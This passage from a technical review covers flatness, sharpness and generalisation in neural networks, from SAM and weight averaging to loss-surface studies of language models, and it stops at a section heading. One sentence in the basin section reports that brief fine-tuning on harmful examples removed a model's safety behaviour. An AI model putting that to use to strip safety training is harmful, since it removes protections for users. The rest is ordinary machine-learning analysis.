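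For a small ρ, SAM's second gradient is about g + ρHg/‖g‖, where g is the first gradient and H is the Hessian. Suppose ρ is 0.05 and g has a component of 1 along a direction with curvature 100 and a component of 1 along a direction with curvature 1. The extra term is then about 3.5 along the steep direction and 0.035 along the shallow one. SAM therefore moves about 4.5 times as far as ordinary gradient descent along the steep direction, and almost the same distance along the shallow one. The extra term is also the gradient of ρ‖g‖, so SAM in effect penalises the size of the gradient.

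Each SAM update needs two gradients instead of one. To keep the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues also ran ordinary training for twice as many epochs and reported the better of the two results. The table shows some of their test errors, averaged over five runs. AutoAugment is a stronger form of data augmentation.

| Network and augmentation | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, SAM |
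|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, basic | 3.5% | 2.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% |
| WideResNet, AutoAugment | 2.2% | 1.6% | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| Shake-Shake, basic | 2.7% | 2.3% | 17.0% | 15.1% |
| PyramidNet, basic | 4.0% | 2.7% | 19.7% | 14.6% |

SAM lowered the test error in every setting tested on these two datasets, including networks that already used strong regularisation. These improvements don't by themselves show why SAM works.

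Foret and colleagues illustrate SAM with two plots, one showing a sharp basin from ordinary training and the other a wide basin from training with SAM. The sharp basin belongs to a 56-layer network without skip connections that Li and colleagues had published. Li and colleagues' network of that type still misclassified 6.5% of its training images, so the difference between the plots may partly reflect how well each network had fitted the data.

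### Whether flatness explains SAM's gains

The exact gradient of SAM's objective contains a term with second derivatives, which SAM leaves out to save time. When Foret and colleagues included this term in an initial experiment, test performance got worse. If SAM's gains came simply from lowering the worst-case loss near the current weights, one would expect a more accurate gradient of that loss to help.

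How well SAM works also depends on how many examples share an uphill step. Foret and colleagues split each training batch evenly across eight graphics processors. Each processor computed an uphill step from its own examples, and the update used the average of the resulting gradients. They report that SAM works better this way than when all the processors share one step. They call the corresponding measure of sharpness m-sharpness, where m is the number of examples that share a step.

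This is hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation, because a step based on more examples better approximates the worst direction on the full training surface. But it may only mean that a different kind of sharpness matters. Suppose each of 100 training examples has a loss with curvature 100 along only one direction, and these directions are perpendicular. The average loss then has curvature 1 along each of them, so the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is 1 and the trace is 100. A shared step of length 0.1 from the minimum raises the average loss by at most 0.005. If every example gets its own worst step, the average rise is 0.5, which depends on the trace. Sharing each step among fewer examples therefore moves the penalty from the largest eigenvalue towards the trace.

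Separate steps also penalise disagreement between examples. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1, the gradients cancel in a shared step but not in separate ones. This disagreement is different from curvature, and penalising either one could contribute to SAM's gains.

Evidence also suggests that flatness is not the whole explanation. In Mason-Williams and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained with SAM had higher measured sharpness than unregularised ones. Wen and colleagues found a case where SAM reached a very flat solution that did badly on new data.

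Stability analysis asks a narrower question, namely which minima SAM can stay close to once it is there. Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, analysed squared error near a minimum with zero loss, treating the network as a linear function of its weights. They derived a ceiling on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue at any minimum where SAM is stable:

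λ_max ≤ ∛(bΓ/(2ρη²))

Here b is the batch size and Γ is an upper limit on the average length of the gradient. If Γ stays the same, doubling the radius lowers the ceiling by 21%, and doubling the learning rate lowers it by 37%.

To test this, Deng and Pang trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100, using two architectures, five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 SAM radii. A larger radius went with lower sharpness, measured by the largest eigenvalue, in all 50 combinations of architecture, batch size and learning rate, and the correlation was statistically significant in 49 of them. In a separate comparison, SAM reduced the largest eigenvalue of a ResNet-18 from 291 to 167, and average test accuracy was 81.1% with SAM and 79.9% without.

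The link to test accuracy is much weaker. When the radius was too large, accuracy could fall while the eigenvalue kept shrinking. Deng and Pang also pooled all the settings for each architecture and compared the ceiling, leaving out Γ, with the best test accuracy. The rank correlation was about +0.9 for both architectures, so accuracy tended to be higher where the ceiling allows sharper minima, a point they don't discuss. Very large learning rates and radii can disrupt training, which may explain much of this correlation, so it doesn't show that sharpness helps. It also doesn't support the idea that a lower ceiling leads to better accuracy.

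### Varying the largest eigenvalue

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, changed the largest Hessian eigenvalue in several ways and checked whether test accuracy changed with it. They stopped every run at 99% training accuracy and, within each experiment, used the same starting weights for every setting.

The simplest of these experiments change the learning rate, η. On a parabola with curvature h, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last, so training can't settle there. A learning rate of 0.01 should therefore keep the Hessian's largest eigenvalue below about 200, and a learning rate of 0.05 should keep it below about 40. When Kaur and colleagues trained a VGG-11 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, in batches of 5,000, the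 largest eigenvalue ended up close to 2/η.

With batches of 100, larger learning rates lowered the largest eigenvalue and raised test accuracy, as the flatness hypothesis predicts. With batches of 5,000, larger learning rates also lowered the eigenvalue, but beyond some point accuracy stopped improving. Some small-batch networks were much more accurate than large-batch networks with about the same largest eigenvalue. The table summarises these and their other experiments.

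| Change to the training | Largest eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger learning rate, batches of 100 | Fell | Rose |
| Larger learning rate, batches of 5,000 | Fell | Levelled off |
| Larger learning rate and batch size, same ratio | Fell | About the same |
| Larger SAM radius, batches of 100 | Fell | Rose |
| Larger SAM radius, batches of 5,000 | Fell | No gain, sometimes a loss |
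| Dropout up to a rate of 0.2 | Fell | Rose slightly |
| Dropout at much higher rates | Fell | Fell |
| Batch normalisation, large learning rate | Similar | Rose |

The SAM result fits Foret and colleagues' observation about shared steps, since many more examples share each step when the batch is large. But the result depended on the architecture. In a VGG-11 with batch normalisation, a larger SAM radius improved accuracy even with large batches, although Kaur and colleagues ran that experiment with only one seed.

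In a small network trained with dropout on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, at a learning rate of 0.1, dropping 70% of the neurons gave a flatter solution than dropping 10%, as measured by the largest eigenvalue, but worse accuracy. A likely reason is that such heavy dropout removes too much information for the network to learn well, and flatness can't compensate for that.

Kaur and colleagues used only one measure of sharpness. They computed it on part of the training set and didn't correct for the scale of the weights or the network's confidence. The trace of the Hessian might have tracked accuracy better. They also reported test accuracy, not test loss. Their results still go further than Dinh and colleagues' counterexamples, which involved rescaling networks by hand, because here ordinary training methods produced flatter solutions that were often no more accurate.

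### Averaging weights

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) finds solutions that look wider without searching for flat regions. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) take a trained or partly trained network and continue training with a learning rate that stays high or repeatedly jumps back up. The weights keep moving, and SWA averages copies saved along the way. If the network has batch normalisation, one more pass over the data recomputes the stored means and variances. On CIFAR-100, SWA raised test accuracy by more than 1.3 percentage points for three architectures. On ImageNet, ten epochs of SWA added 0.8 points for a ResNet-50.

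For a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, Izmailov and colleagues drew a plane through three points on the training path and plotted training loss and test error over it. The two surfaces had similar shapes but were shifted relative to each other. The saved weights lay around the edge of the low region, and their average lay inside it, near its centre on the test surface. Compared with ordinary training, stochastic weight averaging (SWA) ended with a slightly higher training loss and a test error about 1.5 percentage points lower.

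Plotting both surfaces reveals a shift that a plot of training loss alone would hide. But the training surface shows cross-entropy plus a weight-decay penalty, while the test surface shows the share of wrong answers, so part of the mismatch may come from comparing different quantities. The plots also don't show whether the test loss fell. Izmailov and colleagues also plotted both quantities along ten random directions, and the curves around the averaged solution were wider. They used steps of fixed length without scaling them to the weights, so a difference in the size of the weights may have contributed to the extra width.

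Averaging can also help without any change in curvature. Suppose the weights bounce around a minimum along a direction with curvature h, and their position has variance σ². On average, the loss exceeds its minimum by hσ²/2. The average of ten independent positions has variance σ²/10, so its expected excess loss is ten times smaller, even though h is the same everywhere. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) likewise suggests that averaging reduces noise and might substitute for lowering the learning rate.

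Noise reduction can't be the whole explanation, because it would also lower the training loss, and SWA's training loss was slightly higher than ordinary training's. The averaged weights' more central position probably matters too, as He and colleagues' work on asymmetric valleys suggests. Width alone does not seem to be enough, since Izmailov and colleagues report that Entropy-SGD found wider solutions than ordinary training but did about equally well on new data.

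### Networks trained to fail on new data

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, set out to produce networks that fit the training set and fail on new data. They added a poison set, drawn from the same distribution as the training set, and rewarded wrong answers on it. If p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer, the loss is

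(1 − β) × [average of −ln p over the training set] + β × [average of −ln(1 − p) over the poison set]

where β is the share of each batch that comes from the poison set. A large enough network can bring both terms close to zero.

Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of house numbers, with and without poisoning. Both networks classified every training image correctly, but test accuracy was 97.1% for the normal network and 28.2% for the poisoned one. In slices with filter normalisation, the normal network lay in a wide basin and the poisoned network in a much sharper basin. On a toy dataset with two input variables, they could also draw the boundaries between the classes. In the poisoned network, the training points sat on small islands or at the tips of narrow peninsulas, where a slight change in the weights could put them on the wrong side of a boundary.

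When they started the poisoned training from points along an ordinary training path, they found bad minima close to each one. They explain that ordinary training avoids these minima because their basins have much less volume than those of good minima. A basin here is the region around a minimum where the loss stays below 0.1. If r is the distance to its edge in a random direction, its volume in n dimensions is proportional to the average of rⁿ. Their ResNet for CIFAR-10 had 269,722 weights, and in that many dimensions, making a basin 10% wider multiplies its volume by 1.1 to the power of 269,722, or more than 10 to the power of 11,000. For the house-number networks, they estimated that the good basins were larger by a factor of at least 10 to the power of 10,000, so a random search would almost never end in a bad one.

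The size of this estimate is unreliable. The average of rⁿ depends almost entirely on the few directions in which a basin extends furthest, and the 3,000 random directions that Huang and colleagues sampled are unlikely to include them. They also acknowledge that they don't know how to define volume properly when rescaling the weights leaves the network unchanged. Training also isn't a random search. However, they trained a VGG-13 with 13 different methods, two of which use no gradients, and the resulting networks all did far better on new images than a linear model. This suggests that the success of ordinary training doesn't depend on one optimiser.

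The experiment is also limited as evidence about cause and effect, because Huang and colleagues forced the test error up and then observed that sharpness had risen. A network that gets the training images right but similar poison images wrong needs class boundaries very close to the training images, and those boundaries could cause both the sharpness and the errors.

### Sharp solutions without test errors

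Mason-Williams and colleagues found a way to tighten the boundary without causing errors. They trained small networks to tell which of two circles, one inside the other, each of 100 points was on. They varied the inner circle's radius from 0 to 0.9 times the outer circle's, and trained 100 networks at each setting. Every network classified both the training and test sets perfectly, but the Fisher-Rao norm and Relative Flatness both rose as the circles moved closer together.

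They also gave some of the points random labels to test memorisation. The networks trained on these labels did worse on new data and were orders of magnitude sharper, as measured by Relative Flatness, than any of the networks with closely spaced circles. Fitting the random labels also took many more epochs, so the training budget was 20,000 epochs instead of 300. Sharpness can therefore accompany memorisation, but a sharp network has not necessarily memorised anything.

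The test loss could have changed even though accuracy stayed perfect. Suppose that the outer circle has a radius of 1, the boundary lies halfway between the circles, and the margin grows by 20 for each unit of distance from the boundary. With an inner radius of 0.1, every point has a margin of 9 and a loss of about 0.0001. With an inner radius of 0.9, the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.31. The second network would be much sharper and have a much higher test loss, while still classifying every point correctly. Something similar may have happened in the experiment, because all the networks with correct labels trained for the same 300 epochs. The results count against treating sharpness as a sign of test errors, but they leave open whether it tracked test loss.

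### Rewarding sharpness

*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) examines grokking, in which a network fits its training set and only much later begins to do well on new data. A small transformer was trained on modular arithmetic, where the answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number. Relative Flatness, a measure that is high for sharp solutions, stayed high while the network memorised the training examples and fell steeply around the time it began to generalise. Neural collapse, the tendency of a network's internal representations to cluster tightly by class, had begun earlier.

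Han and colleagues recognise that such timing is only a correlation, so they ran an intervention on other tasks, subtracting a multiple of the Relative Flatness score from the training loss to push the network towards sharp solutions. TinyBERT and DistilGPT2 are small pretrained language models, and the SST-5 task is to sort sentences into five levels of sentiment.

| Network and task | Validation accuracy, ordinary training | With sharpness rewarded |
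|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | about 78% | about 60% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | about 42% | about 38% |
| TinyBERT, SST-5 | about 44% | about 38% |
| DistilGPT2, SST-5 | about 45% | about 37% |

All these networks reached nearly 100% training accuracy. When Han and colleagues removed the reward after 150 or 200 epochs, accuracy rose to about the ordinary level, and on CIFAR-10 the score fell from 2,210 to 1.9. They describe this as strong evidence that flatness is necessary for generalisation, although elsewhere they call flatness "potentially necessary".

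The recovery has other possible causes. When the researchers removed the reward on CIFAR-10, they also raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, began to lower it gradually, and added weight decay. They made similar changes on the other tasks.

The reward also pushed the networks towards giving every class the same probability. It used the upper bound ‖W‖²‖h‖²(1 − ‖p‖²), where W is the last layer's weights, h is its input and p is the predicted probabilities. To keep training stable, Han and colleagues fixed ‖h‖ at 1 and capped ‖W‖ at 50 on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, 1 − ‖p‖² is at most 0.9, which it reaches when every class has a probability of 0.1. The highest possible score was therefore 50² × 0.9, or 2,250, and the network reached 2,210. On ImageNet-100, where the cap was 150, the network reached 22,213 out of a possible 22,275.

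Scores so close to the maximum require the probability to be spread almost evenly over the classes. On CIFAR-10, a score of 2,210 corresponds to a probability of about 0.22 for the top class and 0.09 for each of the others. The reward halves the raw outputs before computing these probabilities, and if the reported score does too, the network's actual top probability was about 0.42. Either way, the network had very low confidence even on training images it classified correctly. Because the gaps between the right class and the wrong ones were so small, slight differences in a new image could change the predicted class. This may explain the lower accuracy without flatness playing any role.

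Han and colleagues' additional runs on CIFAR-10 also weaken the claim that flatness is necessary. With a reward one tenth as strong, Relative Flatness stayed high but validation accuracy was only slightly below 78%. Mason-Williams and colleagues' ResNet-18 with data augmentation is a clearer exception. It reached 88.6% test accuracy with a Relative Flatness of 2,903, which is higher than in Han and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiment. The training methods differed, but a condition that is necessary in general should hold for both.

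Opazo repeated the experiment in longer runs and confirmed that the reward does harm, lowering test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 10.6 points. Accuracy recovered after the reward ended and the optimiser settings changed. The resemblance to grokking was less consistent. Five runs showed only one of its two signs, with three memorising the training set and two falling ten points behind ordinary training. On modular addition, no run that generalised had the required delay of 3,000 steps, though three had not generalised after 100,000 steps.

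Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes the bound but not the classifier's predictions, so the reward can also push classifiers that give identical predictions in different directions. Opazo's pairs of ResNets differed only by a large shift of this kind, yet gave very different predictions after a single update. A version of the experiment that used the exact Relative Flatness did not settle whether flatness is necessary.

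Han and colleagues note that, in earlier work, training for lower Relative Flatness had not improved test performance much, even though rewarding sharpness hurt it. They suggest that ordinary training already favours flat solutions, which would leave little to gain. But this asymmetry would also arise if rewarding sharpness hurt performance by making predictions less confident. Ordinary training already makes classifiers confident, so lowering Relative Flatness further would have little effect on which class they predict.

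## Observations of large language models

During pre-training, the first stage of training, a large language model learns to predict the next token and sees most of its training text only once. The loss on a new batch, measured before the update, therefore estimates the held-out loss, which is the test loss on text kept out of training. The Akaike criterion, which divides the number of weights by the number of examples, would give a generalisation gap of about 0.002 for a model with seven billion weights and four trillion training tokens. Its assumptions don't hold for such a model, but the figure gives a sense of scale.

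Flatness can hardly explain such a small gap between training and held-out loss. Researchers instead ask whether geometry predicts how well a model does on later tasks, or how much it forgets when its weights change. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) points out that results based on generalisation bounds don't carry over to language modelling. For a simplified language of nested brackets, it proves that many models reach a good pre-training loss, and that the flattest learns the most useful features for later tasks. This result relates flatness to later performance among models with equal loss, so it doesn't link flatness to held-out loss.

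The argument about forgetting is more direct. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised dataset, moves the weights by some step Δ. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the resulting rise in the pre-training loss as

½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

where κ is the curvature along Δ. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 2, a curvature of 0.05 raises the loss by 0.1 and a curvature of 0.25 raises it by 0.5. The shift argument for ordinary test loss relies on a hypothetical displacement between two surfaces, but here the weights really do move. The formula still holds only for small steps from a point where the slope is close to zero.

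### Critical sharpness

Finding the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is impractical for large models. It can take hundreds of Hessian-vector products, and the fast attention code in these models often can't compute second derivatives. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, use a cheaper measure called critical sharpness. They take the direction of the optimiser's next update and look for the smallest learning rate, η_c, at which that update would raise the loss. Critical sharpness is then

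λ_c = 2/η_c

Researchers can find η_c by doubling or halving the learning rate until they have an interval that contains η_c, then repeatedly halving the interval. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

On a parabola, critical sharpness equals the curvature. For ordinary gradient descent on a roughly quadratic loss with many weights, it is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared components of the gradient along the corresponding eigenvectors. Suppose there are two such directions, with curvatures 100 and 1. If the gradient has equal components along them, critical sharpness is 50.5. If the component along the direction with curvature 1 is ten times the other, critical sharpness is about 2. Critical sharpness can therefore change because the gradient turns, even if the Hessian stays the same.

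After tests on small networks, Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness in saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an openly released model with seven billion weights. Its developers pre-trained it on four trillion tokens of web text, then "mid-trained" it on 50 billion tokens from a curated mix. Critical sharpness fell quickly at the start and then rose through the rest of both stages. This rise would be expected when the learning rate decays, because smaller steps remain stable in sharper regions. The study does not compare sharpness with held-out loss, so the result describes only training behaviour.

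Kalra and colleagues also asked how much web text to include when training the model further on mathematics. They computed an update from a mixture of the two and found the smallest learning rate at which it would raise the loss on a third dataset. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the corresponding "relative" critical sharpness was about ten times higher for web text than for the other tasks. The curves for the tasks crossed at about 70% web text, where the model could take the largest step without raising the loss on any task.

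They then trained the model on one billion tokens with various mixtures and learning rates, and judged the results by benchmark accuracy rather than held-out loss. Little web text and a high learning rate generally gave the highest accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The best compromise was about 60% web text, close to the predicted 70%.

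Relative sharpness can be high even where the surface is gently curved. For a quadratic loss, it equals the curvature along the update divided by the rate at which the update initially lowers the loss. An update computed from mathematics data may barely lower the loss on web text, which would make the ratio large. Part of the tenfold difference may therefore come from gradients that point in different directions.

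### How sharpness changes during pre-training

In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models, mostly with 93 or 170 million weights, on educational web pages. They tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalues and plotted the loss along a random direction. Sharpness was very low before training, jumped after the first update and then fell steeply.

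This early peak helps explain why practitioners raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, a practice called warmup. When Zhou and colleagues shortened warmup to 16 steps, the loss temporarily stopped falling in every setting, and higher learning rates caused larger spikes. For peak learning rates between about 0.0005 and 0.004, the best warmup length grew in proportion to the learning rate. At about 0.008, it stayed at 1,024 steps.

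Later in training, batch size had a large effect. Zhou and colleagues trained the 170-million-weight model for 20,480 steps with five batch sizes, from 0.49 million to 7.8 million tokens, at the same learning rate. Larger batches led to lower held-out loss but narrower basins, so the flatter models did worse. But the run with the largest batches used about 160 billion tokens and the run with the smallest about 10 billion, so the extra data could explain the lower loss. Per token, small batches lowered the loss faster. The slices also lack filter normalisation, so differences in the size of the weights may have affected the apparent widths.

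Zhou and colleagues explain the trade-off between depth and width with a model of noisy training. In this model, training is most likely to end in the basin with the lowest value of

F = L + (τ/2) × ln(det H)

In the formula F = L + (τ/2) ln(det H), L is the loss at the bottom of the basin, det H is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and τ is the noise level, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Suppose basin A has a loss 0.01 lower than basin B, but its ln(det H) is 10 higher. When τ is 0.008, F is 0.03 lower for B, and training is about 40 times as likely to end there. Making the batch 16 times larger cuts τ to 0.0005, and training is then more likely to end in A.

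The model implies that a larger batch and a lower learning rate should have similar effects. Zhou and colleagues found almost the same loss curves whether they multiplied the batch size by 16, divided the learning rate by 16, or changed both by a factor of four. Dividing the learning rate by four alone gave a clearly different curve. Starting with small batches and enlarging them late in training reached nearly the same held-out loss as using the largest batch throughout, with about a quarter of the tokens. These experiments support the role of noise in lowering the loss, but they don't show that basin width affects it. The formula is only a rough guide for transformers, because it requires every eigenvalue to be positive, and rescaling symmetry creates directions with no curvature.

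### Basins in benchmark scores

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, plotted flat-bottomed basins around models with seven or eight billion weights. The vertical axis shows benchmark scores instead of the usual loss. The benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, a programming test, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests for which they judged whether each response was safe. They inverted the scores and rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1. The scores barely changed up to a certain distance along a random direction, then collapsed.

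Like test error, a benchmark score can stay constant while the loss rises. For example, if a model always picks the more probable of two answers, its score doesn't change when the correct answer becomes less probable but remains the more probable of the two.

| Noise added to the weights | Probability of the right answer | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Small | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1 |
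| Medium | 0.51 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Large | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0 |

When Chen, Wei and colleagues plotted likelihood instead of whether the answers were correct, the surface was smooth. They argue that a threshold effect does not fully explain the basins, because within a basin the models often worded their answers differently while still reaching the right result. A flat region in the basin plots shows that the model's answers tolerate noise, but the loss may still be rising there.

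Along the worst direction found, all the scores collapsed almost immediately. Random directions average over the curvatures, so plots along them can differ this much from plots along the worst direction, even for the same model. The direction towards an official fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B resembled a random one, while fine-tuning on a general set of instructions gave a narrower basin. Ten steps of training on harmful examples destroyed the model's safety behaviour but left its other abilities intact.

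The paper also proves that, for a model with random noise added to its weights, a wide basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ per weight, moving the weights a distance d lowers the average score by at most d/(σ√(2π)). For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper uses a σ of 0.003, so the bound stops being informative once the weights have moved a total distance of 0.0075. The noise itself moves the seven billion weights a distance of about 250, so the guarantee covers only extremely small changes. None of these plots compares sharpness with held-out loss.

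### Sensitivity after long pre-training

Chen, Wei and colleagues report that basins widened during the pre-training of a model with 127 million weights, and suggest that training for longer might make models more robust. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, when they fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction-following and about 2% worse on science questions. Models with seven billion weights showed no such reversal up to 3 trillion tokens.

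Those checkpoints came from a single run, so their learning rates differed. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained separate models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the weights and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, on web text. For a fixed amount of noise, perplexity rose more in models pre-trained on more tokens. With enough noise, the models with the longest pre-training had higher perplexity than those with less. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

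Springer and colleagues measured language models' held-out perplexity and their sensitivity to noise added to the weights. Longer pre-training lowered perplexity but increased sensitivity, so the more sensitive models had lower held-out loss before noise was added. This doesn't show that sensitivity was beneficial, because the amount of training affected both. The noise was proportional to the size of the starting weights, not the trained ones, so growth or shrinkage of the weights during training may have contributed to the difference in sensitivity.

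Their analysis of a two-layer linear network suggests one mechanism. During pre-training, the network learns strong features first and weak ones later. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s², but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise, which adds 2dγ²s to the loss, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. With a width of 100 and noise of 0.05, learning any feature weaker than 0.5 raises the noisy network's loss overall.

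The disagreement with Chen, Wei and colleagues may partly reflect the stage of training. Their 127-million-weight model was trained on roughly 160 tokens per weight. Springer and colleagues trained their 30-million-weight models on about 130 to 4,300 tokens per weight, so most of their evidence comes from much longer training. The learning rate may matter too. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the problem to the rise in sharpness as the learning rate decays, which fits the OLMo-2 measurements. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) instead emphasises limited capacity, and finds that larger models trained on fewer tokens are easier to fine-tune.

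### Pre-training methods that reduce forgetting

Watts and colleagues tested whether methods that favour flat regions reduce forgetting. They pre-trained models with 20 to 150 million weights using either SAM or AdamW, a standard optimiser, and fine-tuned them on five datasets. When they fine-tuned 60-million-weight models on computer code to the same fine-tuning loss, the pre-training loss rose by about 0.1 for the model pre-trained with SAM and about 0.5 for the one pre-trained with AdamW. Before fine-tuning, however, the models pre-trained with SAM had similar or higher held-out loss. SAM also led to less forgetting between models with equal pre-training loss, so slower learning doesn't explain the benefit.

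Higher peak learning rates also reduced forgetting, even where they made the original model worse. Lowering the learning rate over the last 20% of training gave the best held-out loss, but lowering it over the last 5% gave the least forgetting. In a larger test, Watts and colleagues used SAM for 50 billion tokens of mid-training on OLMo-2-1B. Its benchmark scores then fell 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics, and 40% less when they stored each weight in four bits.

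These interventions are good evidence that pre-training methods affect forgetting, but weaker evidence about curvature, because the rise in loss also depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that adding random noise to the weights throughout pre-training also reduced the performance lost during later fine-tuning, compared with training with Adam or SAM.

### Flatness as a predictor of fine-tuning results

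In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) predicted the results of more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs from the properties of each dataset and a trial of 100 training steps. One of their 24 inputs, a flatness score based on how much the loss changed when they perturbed the weights, was among the two most influential for predicting MMLU accuracy. But unstable training and poor data can affect both flatness and accuracy, and the researchers didn't test flatness against held-out loss. They raised one failing run's accuracy from 20.2% to 48.7% by lowering the learning rate, changing other optimiser settings and cleaning the data, but because they made these changes together, the improvement can't be credited to flatness.

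In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models on four datasets from real customers and measured flatness by the Fisher trace, which is based on squared gradients. Among models of the same kind with the same data and training recipe, lower held-out loss generally went with better results on the customer's task. Once held-out loss was accounted for, flatness added no reliable information about those results. This broadly agrees with the findings for fine-tuned BERT and CLIP models, where sharpness hardly predicted error on ordinary test data.

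Flatness may still matter for what a model retains. O'Neill and colleagues also compared AdamW with another optimiser, Muon, which reached flatter solutions on all four datasets. The models trained with Muon kept more of their general ability to follow instructions, as measured by IFEval, and did about as well on the customers' own tasks. But Muon worked best at a learning rate about a third of AdamW's, so flatness may not be the reason.

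## How papers use loss-surface plots to argue for a regulariser

A paper can use a loss-surface plot in three ways to argue for a regulariser. The plot can illustrate a change that the researchers have already measured in another way, in which case it needs to be fair but little more. It can check that a method meant to lower curvature has done so, which takes enough runs to rule out chance. It can also help to explain why the test loss fell, but this requires evidence that the test loss would have fallen less if the geometry had stayed the same, which a plot alone can't provide.

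### Three networks on one colour scale

Jamoussi and Kountouris (2026), in *Explaining f-Divergence-Based Regularization via Local Curvature and Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, study a regulariser that penalises a classifier for changing its predictions when an image changes slightly. They replace 2% of the pixels in each training image with the image's average brightness and compare the predicted probabilities before and after. The penalty is a skewed form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For small changes it is approximately

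(α(1 − α)/2) × Σₖ (change in pₖ)² / pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of class k and α is a setting between 0 and 1. The factor α(1 − α) is 0.25 when α is 0.5 and 0.09 when α is 0.1 or 0.9. Moving α from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore has almost the same effect as making the penalty 2.8 times stronger.

For the plots, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under three settings: no penalty, α = 0.9 and α = 0.5. They followed Li and colleagues' procedure and drew the training loss around each network on a common plane with a shared colour scale. The basin is narrowest without the penalty and widest at α = 0.5, and they conclude that the penalty "drives the optimization toward flatter local minima". They trained every network with weight decay, so even the baseline had some regularisation.

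The shared colour scale lets a reader compare the panels by eye. The shared plane probably helps less, because separately trained networks may have their neurons in different orders, in which case the same direction perturbs different features in each.

They also measured the curvature within the plotted plane, using three seeds per method.

| Training | Average loss | Trace on the plane | Largest eigenvalue on the plane |
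|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.01 ± 0.06 | 6.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 2.4 |
| α = 0.1 | 1.03 ± 0.01 | 4.6 ± 1.5 | 3.0 ± 1.2 |
| α = 0.9 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 4.7 ± 3.3 | 2.9 ± 1.9 |
| α = 0.5 | 1.00 ± 0.03 | 3.5 ± 2.7 | 2.7 ± 1.5 |

The averages are in the order the formula predicts, with nearly equal values at 0.1 and 0.9. But if the spreads are standard deviations, the trace without the penalty exceeds the trace at 0.5 by only about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Jamoussi and Kountouris acknowledge that the variability is not negligible. Some of it may come from the choice of plane, and measuring each network on 20 planes would reduce that part without new training. The eigenvalues describe only a two-by-two Hessian, so each network's largest curvature could be far higher.

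An average loss of 1.0 is too high to be the training loss of a fully trained ResNet-18, so it is probably the mean height of the plotted surface. If so, the penalty reduced the curvature near the centre but hardly changed the surface's average height.

The test results come from a different network, a pretrained EfficientNet-B2 that Jamoussi and Kountouris fine-tuned on four image datasets with nine seeds each. Accuracy was highest and loss lowest near an α of 0.5. These results suggest that a stronger penalty helps, but they don't show whether flatness is the reason.

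Greater confidence could also explain some of the flattening. With two classes, the sum in the penalty equals p(1 − p)(Δz)², where Δz is the change in the margin between the classes. A network can lower this sum by making its margins less sensitive to the masked pixels, or by growing more confident, which shrinks p(1 − p) and flattens the training surface. Reporting the training loss of each plotted network would help separate these two effects.

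Jamoussi and Kountouris conclude only that stronger penalties are "associated with" better performance and flatter plots. They also note that their experiments perturb the inputs, whereas their theoretical link to SAM concerns changes to the weights, so the experiments don't test that link directly.

### A penalty on the trace of the Hessian

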